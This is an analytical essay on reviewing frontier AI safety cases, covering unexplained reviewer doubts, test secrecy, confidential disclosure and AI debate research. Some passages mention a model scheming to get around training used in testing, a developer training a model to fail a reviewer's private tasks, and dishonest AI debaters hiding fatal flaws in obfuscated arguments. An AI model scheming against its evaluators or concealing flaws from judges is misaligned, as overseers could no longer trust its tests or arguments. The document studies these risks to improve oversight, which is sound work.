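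The other is Rushby, Xu and colleagues (2015), *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report for NASA. It appeared five years before Assurance 2.0, so it could at most show what Rushby and his co-authors thought earlier. Rushby published an expanded version of his own chapters the same year as *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. There he defines a defeater for a step of reasoning as "any reason for doubting" that the conclusion must be true when its supporting claims are. He also discusses steps that people still can't accept after close scrutiny, even though they can't identify the source of their doubt, so his definition may favour Gohar and colleagues less than the word "reason" suggests. He knows of no rigorous way to measure how large such a doubt is. This is the nearest he comes to the view that Gohar and colleagues describe, but he doesn't suggest that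 people ignore the doubt. He treats it as a difficulty for the argument and suggests that they might weigh the step as they would weigh evidence.

Assurance 2.0 does support a weaker claim, which is that each doubt should have an explanation attached by the time developers close a case. The explanation should show why the doubt was wrong, how the developers dealt with it, or why they can accept it. A defeater card would be a reasonable place to put it. The disagreement is over whether the reviewer needs to have the explanation ready at the start.

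### One sentence against a whole case

One objection is that this gives a reviewer too much power. One unexplained sentence attached to B changes the status of a case that may have taken a large team months to write. The strength of the doubt also makes no difference, so a reviewer who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw has the same effect as one who is nearly certain. Assurance 2.0 includes a way to calculate confidence as a probability, but strictly speaking it applies only to cases with no open doubts, so the developer can't use a high figure to outweigh the reviewer's doubt.

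Unexplained doubts would cause trouble even if every reviewer were honest. Suppose that a case has 200 parts and no mistakes, and that a careful reviewer feels an unfounded doubt about one part in every hundred. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the reviewer has no doubts is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, so about 87 per cent of perfect cases would end the first round unsupported. A doubt also takes a few seconds to write and may take a week to investigate, so a hostile reviewer could exhaust a developer with little effort.

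Ranking the doubts by impact, likelihood and effort, as Barrett and colleagues propose, would help the developer use its time well. A suspicion that the model lacked a browser would rank near the top, because it could overturn B and one rerun would settle it. A suspicion that hacking exercises don't predict attacks on real power grids might matter as much but take months of research to settle, so the developer would probably check the browser first.

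Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model to estimate how likely a doubt is to be right. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play different experts and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a published cyber safety case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, and gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the extra training used in testing. The seven estimates are so close together that they do little to rank those defeaters. The method also needs a description of the problem, which a doubt without reasons doesn't contain.

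Ranking the doubts also changes only the order of the work. The top claim stays unsupported until the developer has dealt with every doubt, however trivial. To finish sooner, the developer has to accept or dismiss some of them.

Deciding whether to accept a doubt can be difficult even when the doubt is clear. Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer's monitoring will detect every new type of cyberattack within one day. They suppose the only remaining doubt is that the monitoring might catch an attack too late. Before accepting that doubt, experts would have to estimate how much harm an unknown kind of attack could do and how likely it is to go unnoticed for more than a day. Those estimates are hard to make because nobody can foresee what the attacks will be, which is why the developer proposed monitoring. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other dangers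 from frontier AI.

There is also some risk that companies will accept doubts because resolving them is inconvenient. Barrett and colleagues say in one passage that defeaters which developers can't readily address become residual doubts, but a doubt that is hard to resolve may still be significant. Elsewhere they are stricter and say that the case has failed if nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt.

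That leaves dismissal, the only quick way to deal with a doubt that has no content. Bloomfield and colleagues allow people to dismiss a doubt as unwarranted but give no test for when it is. Suppose the developer goes through the checklist, reruns a few tasks and finds nothing wrong with B. This doesn't refute the doubt, since the flaw may be somewhere the developer didn't look. Under Barrett and colleagues' rules, B stays unsupported if investigators can neither refute nor sustain the doubt. If that applies to bare doubts, one of them could block a sound case for ever. If the developer may instead dismiss a doubt because it searched and found nothing, the doubt was still useful because it prompted the search. But if the developer may dismiss a doubt merely because the reviewer gave no reason, the scheme effectively requires reviewers to give reasons.

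The most defensible approach seems to be a middle course in which an unexplained doubt prompts a proper search for problems and is dropped if the search finds nothing. Someone other than the developer or the reviewer would have to judge whether the search was thorough enough, because the developer could dismiss any doubt after a cursory search and the reviewer could keep a doubt open indefinitely. That person might also be able to hear reasons that the reviewer would not give the developer.

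## The case for giving reasons to someone other than the developer

On a middle view, a reviewer who can explain a doubt owes an explanation but has some choice about how to give it. They may explain it to an independent body, give the developer only an outline, or disclose the details later.

The people who come closest to this view mostly write about tests of AI models, not doubts in safety cases. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), a guide on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. It advises "selective disclosure" where details could help someone misuse a model or would spoil a test. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to give their reasoning for every conclusion, but let them withhold evidence if releasing it would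 compromise a test. Their co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, though not every co-author endorses every claim.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue most directly for keeping information from developers. In their account, the developer and the evaluator each have facts they want to keep private and facts they need from the other side. A "mutual privacy problem" arises when each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. They list only two things that developers need, which are assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits and that they are handling secrets safely. A rule that reviewers must explain their doubts to the developer would add the grounds of every doubt to that list, so the two sides would clash more often.

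### Tests that a developer could train on

A model that has seen a test's questions during training may do well on them without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, therefore advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private. ISED adds that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the questions rather than a few, because a developer could use the published ones to generate thousands of similar questions and train on those.

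Bucknall and colleagues describe a test of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning. ARC-AGI's creators have a fully private set of puzzles, but o3 could only be reached through OpenAI's servers, which could have recorded every question. As a precaution, the creators instead used a "semi-private" set, which they had not published but were willing to risk. The case is not evidence that OpenAI would have misused the puzzles.

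This worry is different in the hacking case, because training on hacking exercises would normally raise a model's score and the developer wants a low one. But a developer that knew which 40 tasks a reviewer would use could train the model to refuse or fail them. If the tasks leaked into training by accident, the model would tend to look more dangerous than it is, so the reviewer's main reason for keeping them secret is to prevent deliberate tuning.

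A developer could also fix a reviewer's example without fixing the weakness behind it. Suppose a reviewer gives the developer a transcript in which the model helps to break into a company's payroll system. The developer trains the model to refuse that request, but the model might still help to break into the company's email system. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers who know a test in detail may improve the score "in the narrow set of test cases" without improving the property being tested.

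Bucknall and colleagues take their main evidence from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company's software recognised an official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and it made the emission controls underperform at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software without knowing the test procedure so well. Volkswagen set out to cheat, but an AI developer could make a narrow repair in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in a report on third-party assessments that safety training often changes a model only superficially, and that safeguards which block a direct request may fail against an indirect one.

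Still, a developer that never sees an example may not know what to repair. The reviewer could hand over ten transcripts and keep ten similar ones. If the repaired model refuses the first ten requests and complies with the others, the repair was too narrow. ISED recommends a similar check for leaked tests, in which evaluators compare a model's scores on published and withheld questions.

### Details that could do harm

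Some details are dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from tests of biological risk into three tiers: information for the public, information for trusted networks such as government agencies and researchers, and information disclosed privately to those who need it. Specific weaknesses in a model belong in the private tier. The tiers are a precaution based on discussions among experts, and the Forum cites no case of an attacker using a published evaluation.

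However, the private tier normally includes the developer, who has to fix the weakness. ISED likewise says that developers may need detailed findings. Danger is therefore usually a reason to keep an explanation from the public, and only occasionally from the developer. The main exception is secret government knowledge, such as a classified method of attack. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests of hacking ability may contain information whose release would damage national security. The Forum says outside testers are particularly useful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data.

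Giving reasons to someone other than the developer is more complicated when the safety case makes an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think developers should disclose more when they make this argument, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results should contain less that an attacker could use. That is reasonable while the model solves only 12 of the 40 tasks. But if a reviewer finds a way to make it solve 23, a full account of the method could show attackers how to do the same. A reviewer's reasons are therefore more hazardous to share when the doubt turns out to be right.

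### Critics who depend on the developer

Most outside evaluators work under voluntary agreements. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company can walk away if it dislikes an evaluator's terms, so evaluators have little power to insist on access or privacy. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on them. In other fields, regulators and professional bodies typically worry about an auditor's independence once one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of its yearly fees. An auditor specialising in frontier developers might find it hard to stay below those limits because there are so few of them.

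There is less evidence of actual retaliation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that AI auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said there that real-life examples of research being chilled would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection. This suggests that campaigners did not have many, although evaluators who keep quiet to protect a contract are unlikely to publicise it.

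Keeping the reasons secret does little to protect a reviewer from retaliation, because a company that wants to punish an objection can do so as soon as it learns who objected. Secrecy is more useful when the reason would expose somebody else. If an employee has told the reviewer that the testers had only two days for their work, the company might identify the employee from that detail alone.

Changing who pays evaluators would address their dependence more directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to set up. An evaluator would no longer need the goodwill of the company it was assessing, though it would still depend on the industry as a whole.

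Testers can also get legal protection through a "safe harbour", a promise not to penalise them for breaking a product's usual terms of use if they stay within agreed limits. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to offer safe harbours to people who test in good faith and follow established practice. Geiger thought existing law on security testing needed to cover other AI problems too, such as bias and harmful outputs. A safe harbour could stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account, but the company could still hire someone else next time.

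### Who would hear the reasons

Much of this concerns reviewers who test the model. A reviewer who only reads the safety case has no private test to protect and usually no dangerous discovery to keep secret. For example, such a reviewer could tell the developer directly that testers gave the model no web browser. The middle view therefore covers only some doubts, and a reviewer who relies on it should have to say which ground for secrecy applies. Otherwise, reviewers could use it to hide poor work or to protect a commercial method from rivals.

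ISED suggests that impartial third parties should look after held-back tests. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a programme in which companies can volunteer models for testing on unseen data in an environment closed off from outsiders. Its first three tasks are in image analysis, not safety.

Keeping a test secret is harder when the model runs on the developer's machines. Bucknall and colleagues note that some companies promise certain customers not to keep their data, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that a company honours it. Engineers are working on secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that keep each side's secrets from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, a reviewer who refuses to describe a private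 test to the developer may already have sent every question to the developer's servers.

A reviewer could put sensitive reasons in a confidential annex. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. They designed this mostly to protect the company's secrets. Protecting the reviewer's secrets would instead require giving the annex to the regulator and the summary to the developer.

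A company could instead appoint a few employees who have no part in training the model to read the annex. Companies negotiating a merger already form similar "clean teams", which may see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest using this practice to protect developers' information, and there is no obvious reason why it couldn't also protect a reviewer's tests. However, this arrangement would not reassure a reviewer who was protecting an employee.

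Reviewers could also give their reasons to a neutral panel that hears both sides. Bucknall and colleagues describe an intermediary that can see the whole evaluation, checks the facts and tells each party what it needs to know. They expect developers to resist giving up this much control, and recognise that the intermediary would have to be trustworthy. If a reviewer raised a doubt without explaining it to the developer, such a panel could also judge the developer's search for the problem.

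Waiting can make disclosure safer. The Forum would let people share a weakness in a model more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. A reviewer could likewise publish a private test when they retire it. But a board that must decide next week whether to release the model can't use an explanation that arrives in a year, so someone trustworthy has to hear the reasons before the decision.

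In software security, coordinated disclosure means that the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. At the workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini said that AI had no comparable norms. He said it was unclear whom he should tell if he found a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a version of coordinated disclosure for AI that includes a process for adjudicating reported flaws. Coordinated disclosure suits a reviewer who has found a weakness that needs fixing, but not one whose private test would lose its value if the developer saw it.

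### What courts require when evidence is secret

This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to rebut a doubt, and it can make the review worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment from 2023, after the organisation now called METR had audited one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The Frontier Model Forum also finds that reviews of safety arguments work best when reviewers and developers keep talking. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide many of the same benefits by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think the evaluators' independence may justify this.

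Courts have faced a more serious version of the problem. Britain's Home Secretary used to impose control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects with measures such as curfews, and sometimes justified an order with evidence the suspect was not allowed to see. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate could see this "closed material" and challenge it on the suspect's behalf. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), the judge Sir Anthony Clarke explained that special advocates take instructions from the person they represent only before they see the closed material. They then test the evidence and consider whether that person should receive a "gist", or summary.

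A special advocate can do little for a suspect who doesn't know the accusation. In June 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the suspect must know enough about the case against him to give the advocate effective instructions, according to The Times' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). All nine judges allowed the suspects' appeals. UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* explains that the suspect need not receive every detail or all the evidence. But the hearing is unfair if he gets only general assertions and the order against him depends "solely, or to a decisive degree" on closed material.

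The Lords had earlier left room for the idea that secret evidence might be so strong that disclosing it would make no difference, because no answer to it was possible. Macdonald (2009), in *SSHD v AF & Ors*, reports that they then overruled any such suggestion. Similarly, the developer may be the only one who would notice that a transcript came from the wrong version of a model, or from a test in which someone accidentally gave the model a password, even if the transcript is so alarming that a reviewer might think it unanswerable.

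A developer has a weaker claim to disclosure than a suspect who may lose his liberty, since the developer may lose only some weeks of sales. The government also had to justify the control order, whereas in a safety case the developer has to show that the model is safe. But a developer can make better use of a summary, because it can run new tests.

The Lords' rule applies where the closed material is decisive, and this is a sensible limit for reviews too. If the doubt about B is the main reason for holding up the release, the developer should get a proper summary. Otherwise, one sentence may be enough.

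### A summary of the doubt about B

Suppose a reviewer has written software that directs a model through long tasks unusually well. With it, the model solves 23 of the 40 hacking tasks, not the 12 that the developer reported. The reviewer wants to use the software again on the next version and fears that the developer will train that version to fail whenever it recognises it. A neutral panel agrees that the developer should not see the software. The panel and the developer might then receive the following:

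| | The panel receives | The developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | B, that the developer tested the model at full strength | The same |
| Problem | The software, with an explanation of how it works | The testers' software gave up too early on long tasks, so the model can do more than the report shows |
| Result | Scores and transcripts for all 40 tasks | The model solved more than 20 tasks, using the version supplied for review and only the tools that users get |
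| What would answer it | The reviewer's offer to repeat the test in front of the panel | Evidence that better software does not bring the score to 20, or that users could not run the model for long enough |
| Details withheld | None | The software and transcripts, because the reviewer will reuse them; the panel has checked both |

If the developer learned only that "B looks weak", it would have the kind of general assertion the Lords found inadequate. With this summary, it can write its own better software and see whether the score reaches 20. It can also tell its representative on the panel what to ask, such as how long the model ran, whether a person helped it, and whether the scoring program counted unfinished tasks. The representative would take these instructions before seeing the transcripts, as a special advocate does.

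The summary does reveal something, since a capable developer that reads "gave up too early on long tasks" may build software much like the reviewer's. If the developer then tests the model properly, that is a good outcome, because the reviewer had complained that the developer hadn't done so.

A reviewer who is protecting an employee has a harder problem. If only five people knew that the testers had two days, even saying that "testing was too short" might expose the employee who told the reviewer. Under the Lords' rule, a government that could not disclose the gist of its evidence could not rely decisively on that evidence. Dropping the doubt about B would protect the employee but could leave the public exposed to a dangerous model.

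The panel could avoid this by using the tip only to decide where to look. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to see meeting notes and decision logs and interview staff. If the panel asked for the schedules of all the company's recent tests and found that the hacking tests took two days, it could give the developer that reason without mentioning the employee. If the company refused to hand over the schedules and had no good excuse, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors count the refusal against it.

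A panel can keep a reason confidential, but the reviewer must first be able to state it. Some experienced reviewers may distrust B without being able to tell anyone why, even in private.

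## Can a doubt be sound when its holder cannot say where the argument fails?

A reviewer can have good evidence that a safety case fails without knowing where, and some arguments fail in ways that nobody can identify. A doubt is sound here if the reviewer's evidence justifies it, whether or not investigators later uphold it. A reviewer who can't say which part is wrong may also be biased or simply mistaken. Supporters and opponents of requiring reasons disagree about how often such doubts are sound and what a board can do with them.

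### Accepting every step and rejecting the whole

Suppose a reviewer reads a whole safety case, objects to nothing, and is very confident, though not certain, of each step. In the seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined, 99.3 per cent confidence in every part left only about 95 per cent confidence in the whole. Assurance 2.0 has two ways to calculate this. One multiplies the confidences, and 0.993^7 is about 95.2 per cent. The other adds the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7 per cent make 4.9 per cent, so confidence in the whole is at least 95.1 per cent.

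The two methods give similar results when confidence is high but diverge as it falls. With illustrative confidence figures between 60 and 90 per cent for the seven parts, multiplying gives about 17 per cent overall, while the doubts add up to 150 per cent, which leaves no confidence.

A full safety case has many steps. If there are a hundred, each 99.3 per cent likely to be right, multiplying gives about a 50 per cent chance that all of them are right. A reviewer could accept every step and still think it as likely as not that the case fails somewhere. If the developer asks which step is wrong, the reviewer cannot name one, because each is almost certainly right. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every sentence in a book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes it must contain.

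The multiplication treats the doubts as independent, and Barrett and colleagues point out that they often aren't, since the same team and budget may lie behind several parts of a case. If all seven doubts had a single cause, the parts would fail together or not at all, and the doubt about the whole would be 0.7 per cent. Adding the doubts gives an upper limit however they are related, so Barrett and colleagues are wrong to say that addition assumes independence too. If confidence in each of the seven parts is 99.3 per cent, confidence in the whole is therefore between 95.1 and 99.3 per cent, and a reviewer who rejects a case on these grounds ought to think that its weak points are mostly independent.

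The arithmetic also penalises a careful developer who splits one vague step into five explicit ones. The reviewer then has five things to doubt, so the calculated confidence falls even though the case has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to allow for this, an adjustment that Barrett and colleagues find ad hoc. A developer does better to support the same claim with two different arguments. If each has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is only 0.25 per cent.

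This depends on a believable figure for each step. The language-model panel's estimates for eight defeaters ranged from 19 to 73 per cent. Taken literally and treated as independent, they imply a chance of about 1 in 3,700 that all eight doubts are wrong. That result should not be used to judge a real case, because the defeaters came from a template and Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of them.

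The figures are also less certain than they look. Over ten runs the typical spread was between 4 and 7 percentage points, so the method is repeatable, but it may not be accurate because 50 copies of one model share its blind spots. The panel did well on forecasting questions partly because it avoided extreme probabilities, and those questions all had known answers. But there will never be an announced answer to whether "aggregated scores miss real capabilities", which was one of the eight. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to make these estimates, perhaps with help from a model. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the overall figure is more useful for comparing versions of a case than for deciding whether one is good enough.

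### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A reviewer can also doubt a conclusion because arguments like it have often turned out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this to reports that put the chance of a catastrophe very low. Such a report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A reader wants the chance of catastrophe, full stop, and that depends on what happens if the argument is unsound:

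P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe occurs, and A means that the argument is sound. The first row below is Ord and colleagues' example, and the other two are invented.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1.1 in 100,000 |
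| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the second row, the total is eleven times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The effect is large only because the claimed risk is so small. If a report put the risk at 10 per cent, the same correction would hardly change that figure.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Researchers who sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these papers was a safety case, and many of the mistakes would not have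 changed a conclusion.

Their main example is closer to a safety case. Before the American particle collider RHIC started running, physicists argued that the chance of its turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion a year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. A reviewer who had felt uneasy about the original argument would have been right that it was flawed, although the corrected estimate gave no reason to fear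 the collider.

The same problem applies to an extreme figure given for the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. Ord and colleagues were more impressed by a paper Mangano co-wrote, which gave no figure but offered three arguments in sequence. The first was that any black holes should evaporate almost at once. The other two, one about electric charge and one about the survival of dense stars, covered the possibility that they wouldn't.

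An inability argument resembles the third row of the table, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Buhl and colleagues sketched a limit under which the yearly chance of a major disaster must stay below 1 in 10 million. If a flawed case carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a disaster, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000. For a case with a hundred independent steps, that means being about 99.9999 per cent sure of each step.

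The weak point is the 1 in 1,000 figure. Most models with a flawed safety case might do no serious harm, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what value to use. They think those who want to go ahead should argue for a low value before relying on it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the two situations above, the reviewer only suspects a flaw. Research on AI debate provides examples in which the critic knows there is a flaw and still can't find it. In these debates, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge to settle directly. They break it into smaller claims and follow one disputed claim at a time until they reach something the judge can check.

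*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false, but to say which, they would have to make progress on finding the factors, which is too hard for either side.

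This doubt is as sound as any doubt could be, even though its holder can't say where the argument fails. Their reason for it is the result of the test. A reviewer would be in a similar position if a novice had already used the model to break into a power company, but the reviewer could find no flaw in the developer's two-hundred-page safety case.

But a dishonest critic can also claim that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and that they can't tell where. In either case, the judge sees a complicated argument, one person who thinks it probably has no flaw and another who thinks it probably does. Barnes and Christiano found no way to tell the two situations apart except to check enough of the steps, which takes too long if the argument is large. Even an honest argument about a physics puzzle had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often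 had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

People also hide evidence in less elaborate ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a judge questions a single advocate who is wrong half the time. Judges did worse than when two advocates opposed each other, and when the advocates were human, many of the mistakes came from the advocate obscuring the relevant evidence. A reviewer who has only the developer's case to read is in much the same position, although a developer can write a confusing case without meaning to mislead anyone.

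Barnes and Christiano mention that the defender of an argument may be able to show that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one, which could separate good doubts from bad ones. This test is useful for safety reviews. A doubt loses much of its force if the reviewer has had the model, the logs and a month to look, and still can't find anything wrong. But failing to find a flaw in a long document in two days is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

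### Giving odds instead of a location

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. At the last step, a human judgement settles who was right. If Alice named the direction correctly, she earns points according to how far off Bob was.

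Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice must then pick one, and she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities using not much more computation than Alice does.

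That result holds only if an honest Alice knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the main one. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority survives even if nearly a sixth of all the studies are worthless. An argument that needs every one of its claims is much more fragile. Under these rules an honest Alice may lose with such an argument even when it is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. Bob's effort also grows very fast with the number of claims at each step, so the method suits arguments that have only a few claims at each step. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

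An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors. A reader with vague misgivings about that version would have been right, though the main idea still held after the correction.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) sets out rules that work for each question and not only on average. Bob can now either dispute one of Alice's claims or show that her whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob wins by pointing this out. If she says that two-thirds support her when most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then check one at random from those she relies on and catch her at least a quarter of the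 time. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that use human judgements only as answers to questions can need substantially fewer checks.

A reviewer can give a proper reason for doubt without naming a faulty step, by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes. This is a fair criticism of most safety cases. If a top claim needs A, B and C, a mistake in any one of them leaves it unsupported, which is as sensitive as a claim with three supports can be. The developer can respond by adding a second line of argument that still supports the claim if the first fails.

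A reviewer could also use Bob's method. Asked where the hacking case fails, they might give A a 3 per cent chance of being false, B 15 per cent and C 2 per cent, and leave the developer to argue that 15 is too high. These figures would help the developer more than "I am not convinced", because they show where to look first. But Bob loses points when his figures are wrong, while a reviewer who gives every claim a low figure loses nothing unless someone compares those figures with what investigators later find.

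### A doubt that fits every case

"Long arguments often contain mistakes" is true of good safety cases as well as bad ones, so it doesn't help a board decide which cases to reject or a developer decide what to fix. This is a serious objection to the reasoning from *Probing the Improbable*, and to combining small doubts about each step when a reviewer applies the same figure to every step.

Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the situation is hopeless because any argument, including the next one, might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument still reduces the chance that every argument fails. The second objection is that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang,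 Low Bar* (2023), which holds that small probabilities matter when the possible harm is huge, also faces the second objection. It answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

These replies show that the doubt doesn't forbid everything, but they don't make it more useful for distinguishing one case from another. A doubt of this kind seems to belong in the standard a board applies to every case, not in a reviewer's comments on a particular one. If the board thinks one case in a hundred contains a serious flaw, it can demand a wider margin or a back-up argument from every developer, and nobody needs to object first. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A doubt that applies equally to every case will always remain, so if it counted as credible, no case could pass.

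A reviewer can often make the general doubt more specific without identifying which step is wrong. For example, the objection "This case has two hundred steps and no back-up for any of them" applies to only some cases.

### When to trust a hunch

The hardest doubt to assess is a feeling that something is wrong, with no arithmetic or outside evidence behind it. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer much more often than they can write out an argument a layperson could check. The expert thinks in concepts the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar gap for AI systems, where a computation that is short for the system can become far too long to produce in a form people could judge.

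But an unexplained feeling may also be a bias, and Ord and colleagues warn that a project's opponents are as prone to bias as its supporters. Other people cannot tell an expert's insight from an opponent's wishful thinking just by looking, and the person who has the feeling may not be able to either.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing schools, had spent their careers studying intuition, Kahneman its errors and Klein its successes, among firefighters for instance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the person's surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with good feedback. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

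Reviewers of frontier AI meet these requirements for some judgements but not others. Hardly anyone has practice predicting whether a model will contribute to a disaster, because disasters are rare and the models keep changing. A feeling that "this model isn't safe" therefore deserves little weight on its own, even from a distinguished reviewer. But reviewers can get practice at judging whether testers have brought out a model's full ability. Someone who has rerun dozens of tests with better tools has found out each time, often within days, whether the first score was too low. If that person distrusts B, the developer has good reason to rerun the tests.

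Questioning can bring out the reasons behind a sound hunch. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and drew up a list of the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A company could likewise spend an hour asking a reviewer which page first troubled them and which earlier case it reminded them of. The answers may turn "something is wrong with B" into a complaint that the developer can test.

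If questioning does not bring out the reason for a doubt, the reviewer's record can still show how much weight the doubt deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cases in every 100 have a serious flaw. One reviewer feels uneasy about 18 of the 20 flawed cases and 24 of the 80 sound ones. When this reviewer is uneasy, the chance of a flaw is 18 in 42, or about 43 per cent, more than double the initial 20 per cent. Another reviewer feels uneasy about 18 of the flawed cases and 72 of the sound ones, so this reviewer's unease leaves the chance of a flaw at 18 in 90, still 20 per cent. Both catch the same number of flaws, so a record can distinguish them only if it includes their false alarms as well as their successes.

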